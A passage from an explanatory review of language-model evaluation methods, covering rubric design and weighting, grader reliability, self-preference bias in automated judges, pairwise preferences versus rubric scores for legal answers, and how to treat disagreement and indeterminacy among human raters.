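This check provides little evidence about the criteria that belong to only one conversation, which make up most of the benchmark. *MeditronFO* also tested Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, as a grader. It scored 0.698 against the physicians, almost the same as GPT-4.1. But when it graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the results were 6.4 points below OpenAI's published score on the consensus criteria and 6.9 points above OpenAI's published score on the full benchmark. Differences in how the two teams ran gpt-oss-120b may explain part of these gaps. Even so, scores from different HealthBench graders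 aren't comparable, and no single correction would make them so.

### How weights change the winner

Suppose two chatbots answer the parent of the feverish two-month-old. Reply A says only "Take her to hospital now." Reply B calmly explains what to watch for and asks how the baby is feeding, but suggests an appointment in the morning. The table scores both replies with two invented sets of weights.

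| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby seen straight away | Yes | No | 5 | 3 |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | No | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Asks about feeding and drowsiness | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Explains the advice calmly | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Suggests home treatment alone | No | No | −4 | −4 |
| **Score of reply A** | | | 5/9 = 56% | 3/9 = 33% |
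| **Score of reply B** | | | 4/9 = 44% | 6/9 = 67% |

Reply A earns 5 of the 9 positive points and wins with the first weights, but it loses heavily with the second, although neither the replies nor the grader's decisions have changed. Even if every grader agreed on every criterion, that would not show which weights are right. The right weights depend on how much worse it is to delay treatment than to explain it badly. For a baby this young, the first weights are much easier to defend.

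*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for weighting its criteria without a transparent rationale. GAPS instead generates rubrics from clinical guidelines. This gives each criterion a documented source, but it doesn't avoid value judgements, since guideline writers also have to weigh harms against costs.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tested whether experts give more points to more important criteria. They took 60 human-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks and had five expert personas generated by GPT-5.5 vote on which criteria were essential. In the 48 rubrics where they could compare the two rankings, weights and votes had an average correlation of only about 0.2. In 10 of the 48, the correlation was negative, so criteria with fewer votes tended to carry more points. Because the voters were simulated,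 the experts who wrote the rubrics may have been right in some of these disagreements.

Adding up points also lets many small successes offset a serious failure. On *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, models met an average of 60.2% of generic criteria, such as those on disclaimers and communication, but only 38.8% of criteria on the clinical content of the case. The benchmark therefore gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria, which lowers GPT-5.2's score from 52.1% to 32.9%. The drawback is that a reply that meets nine criteria scores the same as one that meets none.

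A rubric can also make some criteria compulsory. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) does this for 284 software tasks that involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, or reorganising code without changing what it does. A submission passes only if it meets every "must-have" criterion and any automated checks. In the fever example, making "have the baby seen straight away" compulsory would rule out reply B under either set of weights.

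All-or-nothing scoring is more sensitive to grading errors than adding up points. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent. With all-or-nothing scoring, a perfect answer to a task with ten criteria would fail about 26% of the time. If the points were added up, it would lose only 3% of them on average.

### What makes grading consistent

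Yes-or-no criteria seem to produce more agreement than finer scales. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria for grading AI-written reports. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second helped improve them, and a third reviewed the result. Automated judges and nine human annotators then graded 303 reports as satisfying, partially satisfying or not satisfying each criterion.

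With three levels, macro-F1 between judges and people was 0.53–0.57. When Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", macro-F1 rose to 0.72–0.76, a gain of about 20 points. Much of this gain would occur even if the judges were guessing. With equally common labels, random guesses have an expected macro-F1 of about 0.33 for three levels and 0.50 for two. Merging two labels also removes every disagreement between them. The 20-point gain therefore overstates how much better judges are at yes-or-no decisions.

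In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade pupils' short answers to science questions. When the number of categories increased from two to five, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The five categories included "contradictory" and "irrelevant" as well as degrees of correctness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a finer scale. Still, it suggests that extra distinctions make grading harder, at least for this model.

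Partial credit also made little difference to the results in *ResearchRubrics*. Google's research agent scored 67.7% with three grading levels and 61.5% with two, and the three agents ranked in the same order either way. An evaluator who wants to reward partial success can often split a requirement into several yes-or-no criteria.

When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to the criteria, macro-F1 for yes-or-no grading rose by only 1 to 3 points. An example can show a grader, for instance, that "cites relevant policy" means naming a particular law. Graders also need to know whether a reply must match the examples or whether the examples are just illustrations. The judge's instructions in *SWE Atlas* state that one item from a list introduced by "such as" is enough.

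Automated judges can apply well-made yes-or-no criteria very consistently. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote each criterion so that a judge could assess it on its own. Three experts reviewed every task, and the team removed criteria that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

| Comparison in *SWE Atlas* | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges with one another | 1,306 | Kappa of 0.74 to 0.84 |
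| One judge with itself over five runs | 510 | Unanimous on 99.2% |
| Three judges with people | 200 | Kappa of 0.78 to 0.88 |

The agreement with people is the most useful of these results, since judges can share a bias. It comes from a fairly small sample, and kappa might have been lower if the team had kept the disputed criteria. Many of the criteria also concern things a grader can see in the code, such as whether an old function is gone. HealthBench's physicians made harder decisions, often about what a patient needed to know.

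Agreement between graders also depends on the replies they grade. In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians graded the same replies from 11 models, and the macro-F1 between the groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across models. The groups often disagreed about plausible replies that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Rubric writers can reduce this disagreement by stating in the criterion whether an implied answer counts.

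### How rubrics fail

Aich and colleagues developed RIFT, a classification of nine rubric faults, from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. The examples here adapt those faults to the fever question.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Gives good advice", with no explanation of "good" |
| Ungrounded verification | "States the correct dose", with no dose for the grader to check against |
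| Bundled requirements | "Is accurate, calm and complete", as a single item |
| Missing criteria | No criterion about having the baby seen |
| Excessive rigidity | "Uses the exact words 'seek urgent care'" |
| Redundancy | "Is clear" and "is easy to understand", as separate items |
| Hackability | "Lists at least ten symptoms", so padding earns points |
| Misalignment | "Explains how vaccines work" |
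| Miscalibrated weights | 5 points for headings and 1 for sending the baby to a doctor |

Vague, uncheckable and bundled criteria mainly make graders inconsistent, so a reliability study may reveal them. The other six faults can remain even when graders agree perfectly. A missing criterion is especially hard to notice because it leaves no trace in the scores.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used an earlier version of RIFT to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with 1,135 physician-written criteria. A majority of five language models found a missing criterion in 89.1% of the conversations. This figure deserves little confidence. The models' average agreement about where a fault occurred was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of fault, whereas their kappas for whether replies met the criteria were 0.74 to 0.88. Language models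 may also report faults too readily. In a separate test by Aich and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 classified just 18% of unaltered expert rubrics as free of faults.

The evidence on bundled criteria is stronger because Dixit and Hosseini also measured how bundling affects scores. Suppose a 6-point criterion requires "at least one of" three warning signs. A reply that names one sign gets all 6 points. If the evaluator splits the criterion into three 2-point items, the same reply gets only 2. Splitting an "all of the following" criterion instead raises the score of a reply that meets only some of the requirements, because it now gets partial credit.

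When they split the criteria and had the same judge regrade the same replies, scores moved in the predicted directions. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points in conversations with "at least one of" criteria and rose by about 19 in those with "all of" criteria. Scores over the whole benchmark changed much less, and the six models kept their order. The experiment doesn't show that the original criteria were wrong, because one warning sign may be all that the physician wanted, in which case splitting the criterion would introduce a fault.

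#### Halo effects and criteria written by models

A halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression of a reply influences decisions about unrelated criteria. For example, a confident tone might lead a grader to overlook a wrong dose. Asking about one criterion at a time doesn't rule this out, because the grader still reads the whole reply.

*ResearchRubrics* reports that longer reports from the Google and OpenAI agents scored somewhat higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score. The pattern also held for individual criteria. Sharma and colleagues point out that longer reports may satisfy more criteria, or that length may bias the judges. An evaluator could separate these explanations by lengthening reports without adding information.

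Having a language model write the criteria takes little effort, but it can change what they mean. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand the human-written criteria, macro-F1 for yes-or-no grading fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. They suggest that the longer versions shifted the meaning and emphasis of the originals. Human review may not fully solve the problem, since reviewers can anchor on the model's draft and miss what it left out.

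Automated quality checks can favor rubrics that bundle several requirements into one criterion. Aich and colleagues found that merging criteria raised a rubric's average relevance score, because each merged criterion touched more of the task. A model that learns to write rubrics with high relevance scores could therefore learn to bundle requirements. Models may still be able to write good criteria, but evaluators should compare those criteria with ones that experts wrote independently.

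#### Judges that favour their own outputs

Precise criteria don't stop automated judges from favouring their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) demonstrated this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check. They turned each automated test in the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench into a criterion and asked judges whether the code would pass. Because they could run the tests, they knew when a judge had wrongly passed faulty code.

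GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. This may be because the mistakes in its code are harder to spot. But when Pombal and colleagues grouped problems by how difficult they were for the judges, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest of the four groups. These errors were rare, as GPT-5 was right in 97% of its decisions. The bias was also much weaker on simple instructions such as "use no commas", where it was statistically significant for only 2 of 12 judges.

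On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The two Llama judges did not show this bias. Pombal and colleagues measured these bonuses against the majority vote of five language models rather than physicians' judgments, so they are less certain than the coding results. The bias was stronger for penalties and for criteria about communication or emergency referrals.

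A bonus of this size could decide a close comparison between models. In a test on simple instructions, a panel of judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A judge unrelated to any of the models being tested is safer, but hard to find when a benchmark covers every major company.

### The case for rubrics and the case against

The best argument for rubrics is that outsiders can audit them. Anyone who disputes a score can see which criteria the grader marked as met and challenge either the grader's decision or the criterion itself. If the evaluator publishes the individual decisions, readers can also apply their own weights to the criteria without any new grading.

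The method in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of audit easier. It converts a rubric into a fixed checklist and requires the judge to cite evidence from the text, which a program checks where possible. It then uses 200 human-scored examples to align the results with the human scale. When GPT-4o graded student essays, weighted kappa with human scores was 0.71 with this method, compared with 0.44 when the model simply read the rubric and gave an overall score. The simpler method was at a disadvantage because it had no human-scored examples to learn from, but further tests indicated that these examples didn't explain the whole gain. With Meta's Llama models, however, another checklist method did better on summaries.

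Rubrics can also cover qualities that automated tests miss. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of Raghavendra and colleagues' tasks on reorganising code if tests had been the only measure. Pass rates on the must-have criteria were roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower, often because models had left obsolete code behind or done only part of the work. The size of that gap depends on what the experts chose to require, but a developer can read the failed criteria and see what to improve.

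The main argument against rubrics is that quality may not divide into parts. Adding up points assumes that each criterion contributes the same amount whatever else the reply contains. But suppose a reply tells the parent to have the baby seen straight away, then says twenty lines later that an appointment next week would be fine. It meets the most important criterion, but a parent could easily follow the wrong advice. Similarly, ten accurate warnings may each deserve a point, even though listing them all makes the one that matters easy to miss.

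A rubric author can add a penalty for contradictions or for burying urgent advice. This works for problems somebody has anticipated, but less well for an essay or a conversation with a distressed person, where an expert may recognise a poor response immediately and struggle to say which rule it breaks.

A rubric total is usually a formative measure, like the law firm's index, so adding or removing a criterion changes what "quality" means. The total can therefore show how well a reply meets the rubric's criteria, but not whether those criteria cover everything important. One way to test their coverage is to find pairs of replies where experts prefer the lower-scoring one, and ask them why. If they can name the reason, the rubric's author can add a criterion or change the weights. If they consistently agree but can't explain their choice in terms that other graders can apply, their overall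 judgement contains information that the rubric doesn't.

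## Ratings and preferences, and what disagreement between raters means

Some of what experts know about quality is hard to put into criteria, so evaluators also ask for overall judgements. These can be pairwise preferences, like the clinicians' choices on MedArena, or absolute ratings, in which a rater scores a single reply, for instance from 1 ("dangerous") to 5 ("excellent").

### Rating one reply or comparing two

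Absolute ratings depend heavily on who gives them. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews how people and AI systems grade written law exams. In one German practice exam it describes, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts from 0 to 18. The graders had a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points.

Averaging over many graders makes grades more reliable. In a 1968 study that Nagl also cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. But few evaluators can afford 17 experts for every reply, and averaging doesn't remove a taste that the graders share. Grades on law exams, for example, rise with length and legible handwriting.

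Pairwise preferences remove the effect of differences in strictness between raters. Suppose a strict doctor rates reply A 3 and a lenient doctor rates reply B 4. B has the higher rating, although the strict doctor might have given it a 2. If one doctor compares the two replies, the same strictness applies to both and cancels out.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave a further reason for comparison in 1927: people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put a value on either. Most people can say which of two suitcases is heavier but would struggle to give either weight in kilograms. Thurstone assumed that the same object makes a slightly different impression each time, and that people choose whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. Under these assumptions, raters will often disagree about two similar replies and rarely about two very different ones. The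 share of raters who prefer one reply to the other therefore indicates how far apart the two are, an idea that the Bradley–Terry model also uses.

Averaging ratings also assumes that the steps between categories are equal, but the numbers 1 to 5 only put the categories in order. Suppose three doctors rate reply A 3, 3 and 3, and rate reply B 1, 4 and 5. B has the higher average, 3.3 against 3.0. But the step from "dangerous" (1) to "poor" (2) may matter more than the step from "good" (4) to "excellent" (5). If "dangerous" counts as −1 instead, B's average falls to 2.7, below A's. Both sets of numbers keep the categories in the same order, so the ratings alone can't show which set is right.

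The median needs only the order of the categories, but B would have the higher median, 4 to 3, no matter how bad a dangerous reply is. Statistical models for ordered categories can estimate the size of the steps on a latent scale, but they can't measure how much harm a dangerous reply does. Publishing the share of ratings in each category is often more useful, because readers can then see that one doctor in three considered reply B dangerous.

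Preferences avoid the problem of unequal steps on a rating scale, but they don't show how good each reply is. The preferred reply may still be poor, as when the MOOVE clinicians chose between inadequate answers. Preferences also don't show whether the rater favoured a reply strongly or slightly. Comparing every reply with every other takes many judgements, since 20 replies form 190 pairs.

### Lawyers' preferences against rubric scores

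Rubrics and preferences are hard to compare as measures of quality because each method amounts to a definition of quality. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by producing answers meant to differ in quality and checking which method recovered the intended order.

The study used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks include revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and drafting questions for potential jurors. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task. Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. It wrote 50 answers per task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

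The 51 practising lawyers who judged the answers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task.

| | Preferences | Rubric scores | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 1,530 | 1,539 | |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
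| Single comparisons in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling the lawyers | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes | |

Preferences did better on every measure and took less than half the time. Differences in strictness can't explain this result. Every lawyer who used the rubric scored an answer from each of the three levels, so a strict lawyer would have lowered all three averages.

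The advantage of preferences over rubric scores looks huge in the correlations and modest in the single comparisons, partly because the scales differ. A random ranking would have an average correlation of 0 with the intended order, but a random choice between two answers is right half the time. In the single comparisons, preferences beat chance by 16.9 percentage points and rubric scores by 4.2, a ratio of about four to one that is easy to miss in the raw percentages.

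Most of the difference comes from pooling. The 66.9% is how often a single lawyer, choosing between two answers, picked the intended one. To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues combined the judgements of all the lawyers who had used the same method on the same task, about 17 on average, and then compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended order. Pooling amplifies a weak tendency. If 17 lawyers independently pick the intended answer 66.9% of the time, the majority will pick it about 93% of the time, which is close to the 91% in the table. At 54.2%, the majority would pick it only 64% of the time.

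A benchmark that pools many lawyers' preferences can therefore rank the levels well, even though a single lawyer choosing between two drafts would give the intended answer only two times in three. Adding more lawyers would bring the correlation for preferences closer to 1, provided that most lawyers prefer the intended draft in each pair. Adding more rubric scores wouldn't necessarily help, because their averages converge on the order the rubric implies, which may not be the intended one.

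#### How much of the advantage was length

The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. A typical "excellent" answer was about twice as long as an "intermediate" one. Always choosing the longer answer would have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons after Claude had rewritten the weaker answers to be longer than the "excellent" ones. The excellent answers were unchanged, but their win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

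A simple model divides the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. It assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

- before the change, 70.3 = 50 + Q + L
- after the change, 43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. About 66% of the 20.3-point advantage above chance was associated with length. The remaining share has a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57%, so the lawyers' preference for something other than length could account for very little of the advantage or more than half of it.

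This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased towards length. Longer answers may have contained more useful analysis, and the rewritten answers may have improved in substance as well as getting longer. In the original data, lawyers were also no more likely to choose the longer answer when the gap in length was bigger.

Still, under the model, the lawyers would have picked the excellent answer only 57.0% of the time if the answers had been equally long. That is much closer to the 54.2% for rubric scores than the original 66.9%. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so the size of any advantage that doesn't depend on length is unknown.

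#### Whether the intended order was the right one

The experiment uses the instruction that Claude received as its reference for quality, but an instruction to be excellent doesn't guarantee a better answer. A transactional lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and considered the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 comparisons and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. Other methods produced answers that GPT-5.4 could tell apart up to 90% of the time, but the team avoided those methods so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy.

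The most experienced lawyers agreed least with the intended order. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while the three with up to three years' experience chose it in 74.6%. With so few lawyers, the difference may be due to chance. But senior lawyers may also be less impressed by long answers, in which case their lower agreement would be evidence against using the intended order as the reference.

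The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers are often mixed, for example thorough but unclear, and people have to decide which quality matters more. Yang and colleagues tested mixed answers with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It chose the answer with the higher average level in 58% of comparisons and gave that answer the higher rubric score in 45%. The gap between these two rates was similar to the gap for the original answers, but no lawyers judged the mixed ones.

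The rubrics may have been unsuited to distinguishing answers from the same strong model. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on individual criteria that award points, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. "Excellent" answers earned more points than "intermediate" ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Most criteria therefore did not help distinguish the answers, like benchmark items that every model gets right. A rubric with harder criteria might have done better.

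The study supports using preferences to rank similar answers when the reasons don't matter and the evaluator has checked for length effects. It doesn't show that rubrics measure legal quality poorly. Nagl, who cites the same results, still recommends rubrics as the default for exams because they are easier to audit.

### Error around one answer, or different answers

When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they agreed 55.3% of the time, about the rate expected if each independently chose the intended answer 66.9% of the time. They may have made random mistakes about which answer was better, or they may have wanted different things from a legal memo. We can't tell which from the data, because the lawyers usually saw different texts, but what an evaluator should do with the disagreement depends on its cause.

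The traditional view is that each item has one right label and disagreement between raters is error. The evaluator collects several ratings for each item and uses the majority label as the gold label. More elaborate methods share this assumption. For example, the Dawid–Skene model estimates each rater's error rates and gives more weight to accurate raters. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs* (2024) notes that most evaluations of language models assume a single correct response, which evaluators often obtain by asking people.

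Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty disputed this assumption in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They listed seven "myths" of annotation, including the beliefs that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. They argued that disagreement can show that a sentence is unclear or that the available categories don't fit it. Barbara Plank later proposed the term "human label variation", partly because "disagreement" suggests that somebody must be wrong. Researchers who take this view, often called perspectivism, keep each rater's label and treat the variation among labels as part of the result.

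#### A factual question

Suppose ten people label the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true or false, and six label it true. The capital is Canberra, so those six are wrong, and the traditional view that there is one correct label is right here. The 60% figure is a reasonable estimate of how common the mistake is, but it would be absurd to report that the statement is "60% true".

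A majority vote, the usual remedy for disagreement between raters, gets closer to the truth only if raters are right more than half the time and don't all make the same mistake. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 11 independent raters will be right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. The evaluator then needs a reliable reference, such as an atlas for a geography question, or raters who know the answer.

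Disagreement between raters can still be useful. If raters disagree on a question that looked easy, the question may contain a trap or an error, and somebody should check it before it goes into a benchmark.

#### "Is this toxic?"

Suppose raters must decide whether the comment "Typical pensioner, wrecked the planet and wants a medal for recycling" is toxic, and that 80% of people over 65 would say yes, compared with 10% of everyone else. If a fifth of the raters are over 65, about 24% of all raters will call the comment toxic and the gold label will be "not toxic". If 70% are over 65, the share rises to 59% and the gold label changes to "toxic", even though the comment and everyone's opinions are the same.

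No reference work can settle whether the comment is offensive. The majority label reflects who was in the sample and omits the most informative fact, that most of the people the comment describes find it offensive. Perspectivism is therefore more convincing here.

But some disagreement about toxicity is still error. A rater may miss sarcasm, read too fast or click the wrong button. Treating every label as a valid perspective would preserve these mistakes. As with the HealthBench physicians, asking the same people to rate again would help separate mistakes from settled opinions. Comparing groups can also help, because random mistakes are unlikely to produce a clear split by age.

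Publishing individual ratings lets people use the data in more ways than publishing only a majority vote. In Civil Comments, a collection of online comments released by the technology company Jigsaw, 3 to 10 people rated most comments, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. If 7 of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a system trained on the data might predict a 70% chance that the next person will also call it toxic. A majority vote would give this comment the same label as one that all ten considered toxic.

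The 70% is an estimate from only 10 raters, and the true share in the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Evaluators who want to report the spread of opinion therefore need more raters per item than those who only want the majority view, and must decide whose opinions to sample.

#### Raters can disagree without being unsure

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) suggests that a 50–50 split often doesn't mean the raters were uncertain. The study asked some annotators to draw on their lived experience and compared the reasons they gave for their labels with those of a control group.

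| Reasons the annotators gave | Control group | Asked about lived experience |
|---|---|---|
| Drew on their own position, such as a personal episode or group membership | 20.8% | 50.8% |
| Relied on the literal wording alone | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Committed to a single reading | 64.2% | 70.8% |
| Named two or more readings | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The question changed what people treated as evidence, although the support for this finding is moderate (p = .041 after accounting for each participant writing several explanations). It didn't make people more tentative. In both groups, most committed to one reading, and only one in six explanations mentioned that others might read the text differently.

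The result also shows that instructions can change what a subjective reference measures. Annotators told to stick to the wording and annotators told to draw on experience may give considered answers to slightly different questions. Evaluators should therefore publish the instructions along with the labels.

### When opinion is evidence and when it is the thing measured

Which view of disagreement is right depends on the task. It helps to ask whether all the raters could be wrong. Everybody in a room could be wrong about the capital of Australia, so their opinions are only evidence about it. But if the evaluation is meant to measure which of two replies the same people prefer, they can't all be wrong, apart from slips and misunderstandings, because their opinions make up the construct.

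Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "extension" model, in which annotators apply the designers' own standard on their behalf, so designers who disagree with a label can overrule it. In an "evidence" model, the annotators' judgements give the designers a reason to change their minds. Those judgements may be evidence about a fact, or about what a community believes or prefers.

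The table applies these distinctions to evaluation and adds the case where opinion makes up the construct.

| Claim | Role of the ratings | Whom to ask | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This comment breaks our written policy" | They apply the evaluator's standard | People trained on the policy | Somebody misapplied the policy, or it is unclear |
| "The dose in this reply is correct" | Evidence about a fact | People who know about doses | Somebody is wrong |
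| "Most of our users would find this comment offensive" | Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The share who object is the result |
| "These 50 testers prefer model A" | They make up the construct | The 50 testers | Part of the result |

The third row has two possible kinds of rater, and they need different questions. Users in a representative sample should report their own reactions. They don't need to know anything about other users, because the sample as a whole represents them. An experienced moderator should instead predict how users will react, because the moderator's own reaction is only one more opinion, from someone who may not resemble the users.

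This also explains why experts aren't always the best raters. A cardiologist knows more than a patient about whether advice is accurate, but has no special authority on whether the patient finds it reassuring. Replacing patients with cardiologists would make an evaluation of reassurance worse.

Many constructs mix fact and preference. A panel of 51 lawyers could all be wrong about whether a memo relies on a case that a higher court has overturned, but they could hardly all be wrong about whether the memo persuades them. A lawyer's preference for one memo over another combines both judgements in unknown proportions. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model's legal advice is correct should have the law checked separately.

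Toxicity can fall in any of the first three rows. If "toxic" means "contains a word on this list", raters only apply a rule. If it means "likely to drive people out of the discussion", calling a comment toxic is a claim about what people would do, and ratings from a representative sample are good evidence for it. If evaluators leave the word undefined, raters may choose different meanings, and some of their disagreement will be about what the question means as well as about the comment.

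### Raters who accept more than one answer

So far, each rater has had one answer in mind, but a rater may also think that two answers are reasonable. According to Nagl, German examination law doesn't let an examiner mark a defensible solution as wrong if the student argues it consistently and with weighty reasons, even when it differs from the model solution. A weakly argued alternative may still earn fewer points.

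Most rating tasks do not allow for this, because they require one label per item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when evaluators use such labels to choose an automated judge. They call a rating indeterminate if a rater could consider several options correct. This can happen when the item lacks context or a word such as "helpful" is vague.

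In forced choice, a rater picks one option, while in response-set elicitation, the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are "yes" alone, "no" alone, and both.

#### A worked example

Suppose 100 people rate the comment about pensioners. Twenty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 40 think only "not toxic" is reasonable, and 40 would accept either. When the last 40 have to choose one label, 10 choose "toxic" and 30 choose "not toxic" to give the comment the benefit of the doubt. The forced-choice result is 30% "toxic" and 70% "not toxic", even though 60% would accept "toxic".

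Guerdan and colleagues write the relation between the two results as

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of raters who would settle on each response set if they rated carefully. E gives the chance that a lapse of attention turns one set into another. F gives the chance that a rater with a given set picks each option when forced to choose, and O is the resulting share of forced choices for each option.

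In the example, θ* is (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) for "toxic" alone, "not toxic" alone and both. If nobody makes a mistake, E changes nothing. F assigns "toxic" a probability of 1 for the first set, 0 for the second and 0.25 for the third, so

share choosing "toxic" = 1 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.30

Mistakes may affect the result less than how undecided people choose. If 5 of the 40 undecided people missed the toxic reading, the result would fall only from 30% to about 29%. But it would be 60% if all 40 answered "toxic" and 20% if they all answered "not toxic".

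The calculation can't be reversed without knowing F. A forced-choice result of 30% would also occur if 30 of 100 people accepted only "toxic" and the other 70 accepted only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task gives raters a separate option for every set. Adding "both are reasonable" as a third option would meet this condition here.

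#### How the wrong judge can win

Suppose an evaluator wants an automated judge to stand in for these 100 people, and runs two candidate judges many times on the same comment.

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only "toxic" | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Accepts only "not toxic" | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Accepts both | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Says "toxic" when undecided | 25% | 100% | Never undecided |
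| **Says "toxic" under forced choice** | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| **Accepts "toxic" as reasonable** | 60% | 60% | 30% |

Under forced choice, judge B looks perfect because its majority label and label percentages exactly match those of the human raters. Judge A's majority label is wrong.

But suppose a website hides any comment that at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic. It should hide this one, since 60% of the people include that label in their response sets. Judge A would hide it too, but judge B would leave it up. The usual validation therefore picked the worse judge for this purpose when it picked judge B. It penalized judge A for resolving doubt differently from the people, even though judge A shares their view of the comment.

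Language models differ in this way. In an earlier draft, Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models and estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. On a task about whether summaries were fluent, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53%. For the people in the example, the figure is 30 out of 70, or 43%.

The same draft shows how this can affect the choice of judge. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a better estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

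*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the first version of the paper, reported that standard validation can select a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than the one selected with response sets, based on five models that rated toxicity in Civil Comments. The published version from late 2025 reports 31% across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, which is the better figure to cite because it covers more tasks and models. Both figures are worst cases, and standard validation picked the best judge on some tasks.

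#### How far the result reaches

The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues didn't know which other options those people would have accepted. They tried a range of assumptions based on what they had measured in the language models. Their experiments show that the problem can be serious if people fit those assumptions, but not how common it is.

The tests also defined success in terms of response sets. A judge did well if it made the same decisions as a rule like the website's, which counts how many people would accept a label. Response sets are unsurprisingly the better reference for that purpose. If the website instead wanted to predict how many users would press a "report" button, forced choices would be more relevant, because each user either presses it or doesn't, and Judge B would be the better choice.

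Another limitation is the assumption that everyone with the same response set resolves doubt in the same way. In the pensioner example, undecided people over 65 might lean towards "toxic" and undecided younger people towards "not toxic". A single set of probabilities would then be wrong for both groups, and applying a correction based on a mostly young sample to other samples would repeat the error.

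The practical advice is still sound despite these limits. The cheapest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every reasonable option, though this takes more thought and may cost more. An evaluator who already has thousands of forced choices can ask raters for both a forced choice and all reasonable options on a small sample. In the experiments with eight models, 100 such pairs of ratings were enough to choose judges almost as well as with full knowledge of how people choose when in doubt.

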